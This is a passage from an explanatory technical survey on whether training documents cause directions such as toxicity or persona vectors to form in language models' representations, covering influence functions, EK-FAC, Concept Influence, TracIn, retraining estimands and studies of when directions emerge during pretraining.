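# Predicted influence and demonstrated cause: testing whether training documents formed a direction in a model's representations

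## What does it mean to say that a document caused a direction to form?

Training data attribution is the study of which training examples account for something a trained model does. Most of this research concerns outputs, such as which documents led a language model to give a certain answer. More recently, researchers have asked which examples account for a model's internals, particularly its directions, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that correlate with some property of a text, such as toxicity or flattery. The answer matters to developers because leaving out documents that cause a trait to form might prevent the trait, and adding more of them might produce it. Filtering out documents that only look related to the trait discards data and changes little.

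### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, has 28 layers, each with 1,024 numbers per token. Researchers describe activations geometrically because each list can be treated as a point in a 1,024-dimensional space. A representation direction is a vector in one layer's activation space along which inputs with a property differ from inputs without it. Representation geometry is broader and covers angles, distances, and how cleanly groups of inputs separate.

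A model starts training with random weights and predicts the next token in document after document. The training loss measures how poor the predictions are, and an optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps to lower it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights, the order of its data, or both, so two runs on identical data with different seeds generally produce different models. Formation is the change during training from having no usable direction for a property to having one.

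Researchers usually extract a direction in one of two ways, and both need a set $P$ of example inputs with the property and a set $N$ without it. The difference of class means subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, often at the last token. The alternative is a probe, a linear classifier that learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h_\ell(x) + b$ is positive for inputs in $P$ and negative for inputs in $N$. The direction is $w$, scaled to length one. The two methods may give different directions, because the probe is optimized to separate the two sets and averaging is not.

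Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tried both on Qwen3-0.6B with 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions. At the model's best layer, either direction alone sorted held-out examples with 99.75 per cent accuracy, matching the full probe. But a control classifier given only weighted word counts reached 96 per cent, so the high accuracy does not by itself show that either direction represents reasoning. The extraction establishes a difference between two groups of inputs, and the name a researcher gives the direction can easily imply more.

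### Four claims about one document

Suppose a training set contains a forum post full of insults, and the trained model has a direction for toxicity. Someone who says the two are connected could mean any of the following.

1. The post resembles the concept: its text is like other toxic text.
2. The post activates the direction: when the finished model reads it, the activations lie far along the toxicity vector.
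3. A derivative, computed at the finished model, predicts that giving the post more weight in training would strengthen the direction.
4. Training without the post yields a model with a different direction, or with none.

Only the last is a claim about what the post caused, and the other three are poor stand-ins for it.

Resemblance is a property of the text, so it can be computed from word overlap, or from the embeddings of an unrelated model, without examining the model in question. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that it can be a poor guide to cause. They fine-tuned a model of 300 million parameters on 1.56 million short examples, picked 50 facts it had learned from them, and removed all 11,522 examples annotated as stating one of those facts. After retraining, accuracy on the 50 facts fell by only 9 points from a control average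 of 86 per cent. When they instead removed the same number of examples chosen by an influence method, accuracy fell by up to 46 points. Part of that drop was collateral, since related facts also lost about 14 points; the method had picked out examples that teach the general pattern of an answer as well as examples about one fact. The experiment measured answers, not directions, but if the sentences that state a fact are mostly not the ones the model depended on to learn it, there is little reason to trust resemblance for something as diffuse as toxicity.

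Activation scores use the model, but only after training is over. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) includes one called the "Vector Filter", which takes the dot product of a document's activation with the direction. Scoring 1,000 examples this way takes 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the paper's derivative-based score. Kowal and colleagues also point out that text resembling what the model already writes can score high yet teach it very little. Nor can a high score be evidence of where the direction came from, because a toxic post the model has never seen may activate the toxicity direction just as strongly as one from the training set.

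The derivative comes closer, because it accounts for what the model would learn from the document. *Concept Influence* uses its namesake score to estimate how activation along a fixed direction would shift if a training example had slightly more weight. This is a first-order prediction, extrapolated from the slope at one trained model without retraining.

The three scores may not pick out the same documents. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families: word overlap, embeddings, the model's internal states, and gradients (derivatives of the loss). Across seven fine-tuned models and five tasks, they tested how well one method's scores predicted which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above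 75 per cent only within a family, and the only pairings between families to pass 65 per cent were those of word overlap with embeddings. These scores concerned the models' responses rather than directions, and without retraining the comparison cannot show which family is right. But methods whose rankings differ this much cannot all be measuring the same quantity.

### The causal claim as a difference between training runs

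The fourth claim compares a world in which training included the document with one in which it did not. Written out, the retraining effect of a set of documents $R$ is

$$\Delta(R) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[m(A(D, s))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[m(A(D \setminus R, s))\big]$$

$D$ is the full training set, and the data change removes the documents in $R$, leaving $D \setminus R$. The training procedure $A$ turns a dataset and a seed $s$ into a trained model, and the measurement function $m$ computes a single number from that model. $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds. One trains several models with the documents and several without them, takes the same measurement on each, and subtracts the average without the documents from the average with them. A positive result means the documents raised the measurement.

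Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the same quantity for a single example and call it mean influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, add that a study must name the behaviour, the data change and the training process before comparing methods. Statisticians call a quantity specified this way an estimand. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats separating the estimand from its approximation as a main lesson of recent work on attribution.

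Whether a document caused a direction to form is a different question depending on how the data is changed and how the model is trained. Li and colleagues compared removing training examples with giving them more weight, using a clothing-image classifier simple enough for them to compute the effects accurately instead of relying on rough approximations. The two changes ranked the training examples differently. The rankings also depended on the training procedure. Ranking examples by the effect of a single update step and by the effect of re-optimising the model after a tiny change in an example's weight gave correct results that had almost nothing in common.

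The training procedure also determines what gets retrained. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) distinguishes an example's contribution to a learned representation from its influence on the fit of a probe, and tests the second by leaving out all images of one animal and refitting the probe. This is a reasonable test of the probe, but it does not change the network's weights, so it cannot show that the network would have formed a different representation without those images.

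The measurement function $m$ needs the most thought when the target is a direction. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint of the model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The directions extracted before and after had an average cosine of about 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet a newly fitted probe separated the two groups of inputs just as well as before. The training therefore had a large effect if $m$ measures the angle between directions, but none if it measures separability. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that a claim that a direction changed must specify how the change is measured.

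$\Delta(R)$ averages over seeds because a single pair of runs can mislead. In *f-INE* (2025), influence scores were inconsistent from one random seed to the next, and so were the sets of examples that looked most influential. The average is only one possible summary of the runs, and it can hide some effects. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one training point whose removal shifted the mean prediction most, and another whose removal moved the mean only modestly but made the retrained models disagree sharply with one another. An average would nearly miss the second point's effect. Averaging also limits the conclusions one can draw, because $\Delta(R)$ describes what a training recipe tends to produce, which is not quite the history of the particular model a developer has.

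### Changing the data and changing the activations

Much interpretability research intervenes on directions in a finished model, so its results are not evidence about training. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs. In ablation, the researcher removes the activations' component along the direction. In activation patching, the researcher copies part of the model's state from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output changes, this shows that the finished model's output depends on the part of its state that was altered.

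Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that patching one learned direction can change the output more than patching the whole state that contains it. In one example with film reviews, it changed the output three times as much. They attribute most of the excess to the objective used to select the direction, so a larger effect isn't necessarily better evidence. Even a flawless patching test takes the weights as given, and very different training sets could have produced a model that passes it.

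Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. In the training experiment, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model, on a constant amount of clean web text plus a growing share of posts from the forum 4chan, from 0 to 25 per cent, with two seeds for each mixture. Toxicity probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model with the most forum text than in the model with none (95 per cent interval 0.67 to 1.18). In the inference experiment, they shifted activations in the finished models along toxicity directions during text generation. The forum posts made the unsteered models more toxic, yet steering worked better on models trained on some of them. Only the comparison between mixtures is evidence about where the representation came from. However, the total amount of text also rose across the mixtures,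 from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the amount of added text may have mattered as well as its toxicity.

### Necessary, sufficient and contributing documents

The word "caused" is ambiguous even when the experiment is right. Suppose someone sets two alarm clocks for seven. If you take away either clock, they still wake at seven, but if you take away both, they oversleep. A test that removes only one clock at a time would therefore show no effect from either.

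A set of documents is necessary for a direction if training on everything else fails to form it. The set is sufficient if adding it to a training set that would not otherwise form the direction makes it form, with the rest of training unchanged. It contributes if it makes the direction stronger, earlier or more reliable, whether or not it is necessary or sufficient. The formula above removes $R$ and keeps all the other documents, so it tests what depends on $R$ when they are present. A document can score zero on this test and still be sufficient, like each alarm clock, because the others can form the direction without it. Testing sufficiency requires adding documents to a training set that lacks them.

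Training sets often contain many examples that can teach the same concept, so removing some of them may not stop it from forming. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied two concepts in image classifiers, one of them snakes. They ranked the training images by estimated importance for each concept, removed up to 10,000 of the highest-ranked and retrained. Probes found the concepts as accurately as before. The training set had only about 2,200 snake images, so 10,000 removals could have covered them all, but the ranking may not have included them. The result could therefore mean either that many images can teach the concept or that the ranking missed the images that mattered. Konz and colleagues favour the first explanation, but note that they tried only one attribution method.

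Training data is not always redundant, however. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, removed or added a small fraction of high-influence samples while training Pythia models, which changed the emergence of certain interpretable attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Random removals and additions had no such effect. The study examined heads rather than directions, but it shows that a small, well-chosen part of the data can affect what forms inside a model.

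A developer with a filter would therefore want to know whether the documents it catches are jointly necessary for the direction to form. In the Olmo experiment they probably were not. Toxicity probes were on average only about a point less accurate on the model that saw no forum posts, so most of the information they used must have come from the "clean" text. Leaving out 4chan would have made the model's writing less toxic, but the model would still have represented toxicity.

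## How does an influence estimate predict a document's effect on a representation?

Measuring the retraining effect of every document in a large training set would take too much compute, so researchers use influence functions to make a first-order prediction instead. The technique comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

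### From one document to the model's parameters

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters (another name for its weights) and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ for its loss on document $z$. In the idealised case, training on $N$ documents finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(z_i,\theta)$$

Now give one document $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the quantity to minimise becomes $J(\theta) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$. Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes it. The best parameters now depend on $\epsilon$, so call them $\theta^*(\epsilon)$. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

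$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. This is the shift in the parameters. To get the shift in a measurement function $m$, apply the chain rule:

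$$I_m(z) = \frac{dm}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The document's gradient is its push on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into the resulting change in the parameters, accounting for resistance from the rest of the training set. Multiplying by $\nabla m$ gives the effect of that change on the measurement.

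To first order, the predicted difference between retraining with the document and retraining without it is $I_m(z)/N$. For a set of documents, the prediction is the sum of their scores divided by $N$. This sum cannot account for redundancy between documents, as in the example of the two alarm clocks.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, and its loss on each of ten numbers is half the squared distance between the parameter and the number. Training then puts the parameter at the mean of the numbers. Say the mean is 5 and one of the numbers is 14. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for that number is $5 - 14 = -9$, so its influence on the parameter is 9, and the formula predicts that removing it lowers the parameter by 0.9. The mean of the other nine numbers is 4, so the actual drop is 1. The prediction is slightly off even in this simple case because removing one number in ten is not an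 infinitesimal change.

### The Hessian, damping and EK-FAC

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, which measures how fast the slope of the loss along one parameter changes as the other moves. Together the entries describe the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves sharply, a small movement would quickly make the model worse on other documents, so the push from giving one document more weight hardly moves the minimum, while the same push moves it a long way where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ accounts for this by dividing the push by the curvature.

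This calculation fails for neural networks for two reasons. Many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, so the curvature in some directions is zero and the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore substitute the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. They then add damping, a constant $\lambda$ that raises the curvature in every direction, and invert $G + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a curvature of zero becomes 0.001, while a curvature of 1 barely changes.

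These repairs change what is being estimated. The damped formula approximates the result of starting from the trained model and adjusting it to the reweighted document, with a penalty for moving the parameters or outputs far from their current values, rather than the result of training from scratch. Because this estimate is more local, Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and global rearrangements of a model's representation.

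The Hessian is also very large. For a model with 600 million parameters, it has $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) first ignores curvature between different parameter matrices, which leaves one block per matrix. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its block still has a trillion entries. But the gradient for each parameter is built from products of an input activation and a gradient at an output. EK-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so the block factors into two 1,000 by 1,000 tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, which a computer can invert separately. This assumption distorts the amount of curvature, so EK-FAC keeps only the directions found from the two tables and re-estimates the curvature along each from sampled gradients.

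Multiplying in this order also saves computation. After computing $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla m$ once for each measurement, one needs only a gradient and a dot product for each document. Computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus still takes about as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched only part of their corpus.

Researchers also choose which parameters to include. Grosse and colleagues used only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers as fixed. Kowal and colleagues mostly used the attention layers instead, because they found that these gave similar performance with less memory. A document's score therefore covers only its effect through the included parameters, and two studies could score the same document differently just because they included different ones.

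### Replacing the loss with an internal measurement

In most applications, $m$ is the loss or log-probability of a test answer. But the derivation holds for any number that changes smoothly with the parameters, including one computed from activations.

For Concept Influence, the measurement is the activation along a fixed vector $v$ at layer $\ell$ for some test input $x$, that is, $m(\theta) = v \cdot h_\ell(x;\theta)$. Substituting it gives

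$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big[v \cdot h_\ell(x;\theta)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. With the sign restored, a positive score predicts that more weight on $z$ raises the activation. For test inputs, they ranked the fine-tuned model's own responses by how strongly each showed a trait such as "evil" and averaged the gradients of the top few. The vectors came from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of Llama3.1-8B.

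With EK-FAC, the choice of layer limits which parameters contribute to the score. An activation at layer 20 does not depend on the parameters above layer 20, so the gradient of the measurement with respect to those parameters is zero. Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, a document's effect on those parameters adds nothing to the score. It could contribute with the exact Hessian, which accounts for how changes in one layer affect the others.

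Changing the measurement also changes which documents rank highly. Concept Influence and an ordinary influence function differ only in the measurement $m$, but their scores correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of Kowal and colleagues' four fine-tuning datasets.

Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA), the method of Chen and colleagues, narrows the parameters as well as the measurement. Write $\theta_c$ for the parameters of one component $c$, such as an attention head, and $m_c$ for a score of how well that component does its job:

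$$I_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)^\top\,\hat H_c^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_c} m_c(\theta)$$

$\hat H_c$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian for those parameters alone. For a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, the score $m_c$ is the average attention it gives to that token on random sequences, where the content gives no cue about where to attend. The parameters are the head's query and key matrices, which determine where it attends. Chen and colleagues treat the two matrices as one block because a change in one alters the effect of a change in the other. They also compute influence scores during the part of training when the head emerges, whereas most influence studies use the finished model.

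Restricting the parameters reduces the computation and ties the estimate to a specific part of the network, but it leaves out indirect effects. A document might affect a head mainly by changing an earlier layer that supplies the head's input, and MDA would not include that effect. Chen and colleagues describe the formula as a first-order approximation, not a complete causal mediation analysis. To check that the scores are specific, they took the 100,000 highest-scoring examples for one induction head (a head that continues repeated patterns) in the smallest Pythia model and scored them again for every other head. The high scores were concentrated on other induction heads, and most of the remaining heads had scores about ten times lower. This check is useful, but it compares predictions only with other predictions.

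Every layer up to $\ell$ can contribute to a direction, so a direction has no such obvious set of parameters. Anyone applying MDA to a direction would have to justify which parameters they include.

### From a derivative to a dot product

Concept Influence takes a lot of computation, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it step by step until no derivatives remain. In these steps, $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the activation $h_\ell(x)$ with respect to the parameters, $J_z$ is the corresponding matrix for the training document, and $g_z$ is the gradient of the document's loss with respect to the document's activation at layer $\ell$.

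They begin by setting the Hessian to the identity matrix:

$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v^\top J_x J_z^\top g_z = -\,v^\top M g_z$$

This ignores curvature, so the estimate no longer accounts for how the rest of the training set limits the change in parameters. Up to a scale factor, the result is the effect of one plain gradient step on the document from the current parameters.

The cross-input kernel $M = J_x J_z^\top$ describes how a push on the document's activation carries over to the test input's activation. If the model processes the two texts in entirely different ways, $M$ is close to zero, and the document should score close to zero however large its push along $v$. The next simplification sets $M$ to the identity as well, leaving $-v^\top g_z$. This formula no longer depends on the test input, which amounts to assuming that every document's push transfers perfectly to every input. This step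 loses more than any other, because an influence estimate is meant in large part to capture whether learning from one text carries over to another. Kowal and colleagues make the substitution for efficiency, and nothing guarantees that the error is small.

The remaining gradient, with its minus sign, points towards activations that would make the document's text more likely. In the third step, Kowal and colleagues replace it with a difference between two activations. One comes from the answer in the training example and the other from the model's own answer to the same prompt:

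$$\text{projection difference}(z) = v \cdot \big[h_\ell(\text{prompt, training answer}) - h_\ell(\text{prompt, own answer})\big]$$

The relation is only approximate and no longer involves the loss. It also requires data made of prompts and answers. This suits fine-tuning, but an ordinary web page in a pretraining corpus has no prompt for the model to answer.

Dropping the model's own answer leaves $v \cdot h_\ell(z)$, the Vector Filter. This discards the comparison with what the model would have written anyway.

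On the same 1,000 examples, an ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds, almost the same as Concept Influence. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and the Vector Filter took 57. The timings for the two slower methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the full gap is wider. The faster scores were often competitive with the slower ones in Kowal and colleagues' retraining tests, so they may be good filters, even though the Vector Filter is only an activation score.

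### When the direction itself moves

All of these formulas treat $v$ as a constant, but after retraining, a researcher would extract the direction again from the new activations and get a somewhat different vector. The derivation below covers that case. It uses only calculus and is not taken from Kowal and colleagues, who keep the vector fixed.

Let $d$ be the difference of class means, $|d|$ its length and $v = d/|d|$ the unit direction. Write $\dot d$ for the derivative of $d$ with respect to $\epsilon$. Each coordinate of $\dot d$ is an ordinary influence score, with that coordinate of $d$ as the measurement. Since $|d|^2 = d \cdot d$, the derivative of the length is $v \cdot \dot d$. The quotient rule then gives

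$$\frac{dv}{d\epsilon} = \frac{\dot d}{|d|} - \frac{(v\cdot\dot d)\,d}{|d|^2} = \frac{\dot d - (v \cdot \dot d)\,v}{|d|}$$

The numerator is the part of the change in $d$ that is perpendicular to $v$. The part along $v$ makes $d$ longer or shorter without turning it. If $d$ is $(10, 0)$ and a data change adds $(1, 1)$, the first coordinate of the change only lengthens $d$, while the second turns it by a predicted $1/10$ of a radian, or 5.7 degrees. The exact angle is 5.2 degrees because $d$ also grew.

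This derivative separates the rotation of $d$ from its change in length. Measuring the gap between the two class means along a fixed $v$ captures only the change in length, $v \cdot \dot d$. A document could therefore score zero on that measurement while rotating the direction, or score highly without rotating it. Because of the division by $|d|$, the same change turns a short difference vector further than a long one. When $d$ is zero, the direction and its derivative are undefined.

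Influence functions cannot use the cosine between the old and new directions to measure the turn. A small change in a unit vector is at right angles to the vector, so the derivative of this cosine is zero for every document. In the example above, the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.996. One alternative is to measure how far $v$ moves towards a second fixed vector $u$, such as a direction for rudeness if $v$ represents toxicity. This requires one score per document, whereas estimating the whole turn in a layer with 1,024 numbers would require 1,024, one for each coordinate.

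A probe is itself trained, so estimating a document's effect on its direction also requires differentiating the probe's optimum, using the same argument as for the model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does something similar for refusal. It uses a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to predict a model's tendency to refuse from a small set of features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, few of which are active at once. Because ridge regression has an exact solution formula, the method can estimate how a fine-tuning example would change the fitted regression. It separates the example's effect on the features from its effect on the tendency to refuse.

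### Following the training run, or modelling its effects

An influence function usually relies on one set of parameters, those of the finished model. TracIn, the method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, adds up effects over the course of training. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on document $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$, so it changes a measurement by about $-\eta\,\nabla m \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$. Summing over saved checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ gives

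$$\text{TracIn}_m(z) \approx -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla m(\theta_i)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(z,\theta_i)$$

Garima and colleagues measured the loss on a test example and counted reductions in it as positive. Each term in TracIn has the same form as Concept Influence with the Hessian set to the identity, evaluated at a different point in training. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the predicted change in loss at each step correlated at 0.978 with the actual change. This supports the approximation for a single step, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the document, because leaving out one step changes all the later ones, and TracIn uses the later steps from the original training run.

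The choice of checkpoints affects the influence scores. When Garima and colleagues used TracIn to find mislabelled images, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The checkpoint formula also gives scores to documents that were never in the training set. Garima and colleagues interpret such a score as the influence the document would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

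*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence without parameter gradients. It divides the training set into overlapping subsets and, keeping the model frozen, trains a small "steering operator" for each one. The operator reads the activations of one layer and adjusts the model's output scores. It is trained to improve predictions on its subset while changing little elsewhere, as a proxy for the effect of training the model on that subset. To attribute a prediction, *STRIDE* measures how much each operator changes the loss on it. It then finds a score for each document so that the scores in each subset add up to that subset's change, assuming most documents have no influence.

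STRIDE works in activation space, but it estimates how a document affects the loss on a prediction, not how it affects a direction. Dagli and colleagues describe its operators as grounded in retraining, but they fit the operators without using any retrained models. When they compared STRIDE's scores with models trained on subsets of pretraining data, the correlations were between 0.16 and 0.18, which is low but higher than for any other method they tested.

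These methods approximate a document's effect in different ways, but all of them hold many things fixed. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that a document's influence can depend significantly on the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and the random seed, and their notation treats all four as given. An estimate for a direction also fixes the layer and the example inputs, and Concept Influence also fixes the vector itself. The retraining effect $\Delta(R)$, by contrast, is an average over seeds. A researcher could average influence scores across models trained with several seeds, but each score would still be calculated from a model that had already been trained.

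## Does influence on an existing direction show how that direction formed?

Concept Influence and the approximations to it that need less compute start from a vector that a researcher has already extracted, and they estimate how far a training document would move activations along it. The direction forms earlier in training, when the model does not yet have a usable one for the property. A document can therefore move activations a long way along a direction that it did nothing to create, and a document that helped to create the direction may have almost no effect on it by the end of training.

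Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that their fastest scores compare documents with the vector as it stood before fine-tuning and ignore the effect of removing those documents. They leave for future work a systematic comparison of models before and after fine-tuning, which would help separate the effects of the model's existing geometry from the effects of training.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer represents each token with only two numbers. Neutral inputs have an average activation of (0, 0) and toxic inputs an average of (2, 0), so the difference of class means is (2, 0) and the unit direction $v$ is (1, 0). Training then continues on new documents, with one of three results. In the first two, the neutral average does not change.

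| Change | Toxic average along old $v$ | Gap between classes along old $v$ | Turn of the re-extracted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0° |
| Difference becomes (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 45° |
| Difference becomes (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0° |
| Both classes shift by (3, 0) | 5 | 2 | 0° |

A score based on the old $v$ reflects the doubling in length but not the 45-degree turn. The shift of both classes is the most problematic case for Concept Influence, which measures the activation of test inputs along $v$ without subtracting that of neutral inputs. It would give the documents that caused this shift the highest score of the three, although how the model distinguishes toxic text from neutral text hasn't changed.

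Measuring with a fixed vector can also give the wrong date for when a direction formed. Suppose the difference between the two classes was (0, 2) early in training and gradually rotated to (2, 0) by the end. The early model separated the classes as far as the final one does, but the early gap measured along the final $v$ is zero, so the direction seems not to exist yet.

Several other measurements do bear on formation, and all of them require going back to the activations at each checkpoint:

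- The angle between re-extracted directions shows how far the direction turned. This is simplest within one run, because models trained from different seeds need not use the same coordinates.
- Held-out separability is the accuracy of a newly fitted probe on inputs it was not fitted to. It depends on the spread of each class as well as the gap, so if both double, the classes overlap as much as before.
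- The time of onset is the first checkpoint at which some measure of the direction passes a stated threshold.
- The steering effect helps to show whether the model uses the direction, since a probe can find a difference that the model never uses.

Any of these could serve as the measurement function $m$, but researchers studying how a direction formed have to choose one before they look at the results.

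### When directions appear during training

The most detailed record of onset so far concerns persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate weights. A model does not follow instructions at this stage of training, so they described a character called Alex as either cruel or kind and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. Each vector is the difference of class means over the remaining continuations.

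Persona vectors were usable within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They could have emerged earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour trait had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The vectors then kept changing. At the earliest usable checkpoint, their cosine similarity with the final pretraining direction was only about 0.3, and it rose steadily from there. The early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, though later ones generally steered it more strongly. The direction therefore formed almost at once if we judge by steering, but took much of pretraining to form if we judge by cosine similarity.

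Some of that angle may come from how the vectors were extracted. Each checkpoint wrote its own continuations, so the text used to extract the vector changed along with the model. The evil continuations, for instance, became more sadistic early in training. Even at a single checkpoint, Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained evil vectors with pairwise cosines below 0.5 when they elicited the trait through descriptions, dialogues and stories, though all of these vectors steered the model. A cosine of 0.3 across training is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the model than it seems. Running the same text through every checkpoint would help show how much of the angle reflects such a change.

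*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much later onset from steering checkpoints of the CrystalCoder model towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, although the model could express anger in response to prompts well before then. Steering began to work later for sadness, surprise and disgust than for anger and fear. The two studies used different models, traits and extraction methods, so 0.22 and 68 per cent do not estimate the same quantity. Differences in steering strength may explain some of the gap. She, Li and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 40 throughout, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled theirs to the size of each checkpoint's activations, which varies a lot over pretraining.

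### Why the last checkpoint can miss early data

An influence score computed at the finished model does not depend on when in training the document appeared. If the direction formed early, the score is therefore poor evidence of which documents formed it. For example, training on the first insulting posts might lead a model to represent that some texts are hostile and tend to stay hostile. By the end of training, the model already represents this, so the gradients from the same posts mostly reflect details such as names and slang.

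Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show the effect in a two-layer linear network, which is small enough to check. They trained it to list the features of animals and plants. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and later more similar categories such as dogs and cats. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the "dog" example helped it learn "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it began learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made "sparrow" harder to learn. Retraining without "dog" and comparing the losses throughout training gave a similar pattern.

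Lee and colleagues also removed examples for short windows of training instead of the whole run. Removal did the most damage when the window coincided with the predicted peak of the example's influence. This is direct evidence that timing matters, though the experiment used a toy network and measured losses rather than directions.

Adding up scores over many checkpoints, as TracIn does, helps only if some checkpoints are early enough. A developer who saves 100 evenly spaced checkpoints saves the first at 1 per cent of training, by which time several of OLMo-3's persona vectors were already usable.

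Even good scores from the right window would need careful interpretation, because developers usually shuffle pretraining data. Which hostile posts a model is trained on first is largely chance, and different posts might have had the same effect under another shuffle. For a direction that forms this early, a claim about a kind of document is more plausible than a claim about particular documents.

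### Does frequency explain which representations form?

One way to study kinds of documents is to count them. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, did this for about two dozen factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Their linear representation is a map rather than a single direction. If $s$ is the model's activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and $o$ is the final activation from which it produces "trumpet", they look for a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

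$$o \approx Ws + b$$

for every musician in the set. To test the map, they use it to edit the activation for one musician so that the model names another's instrument. The share of edits that succeed is the map's "causality" score. The name refers to this intervention on activations, not to what caused the map to form.

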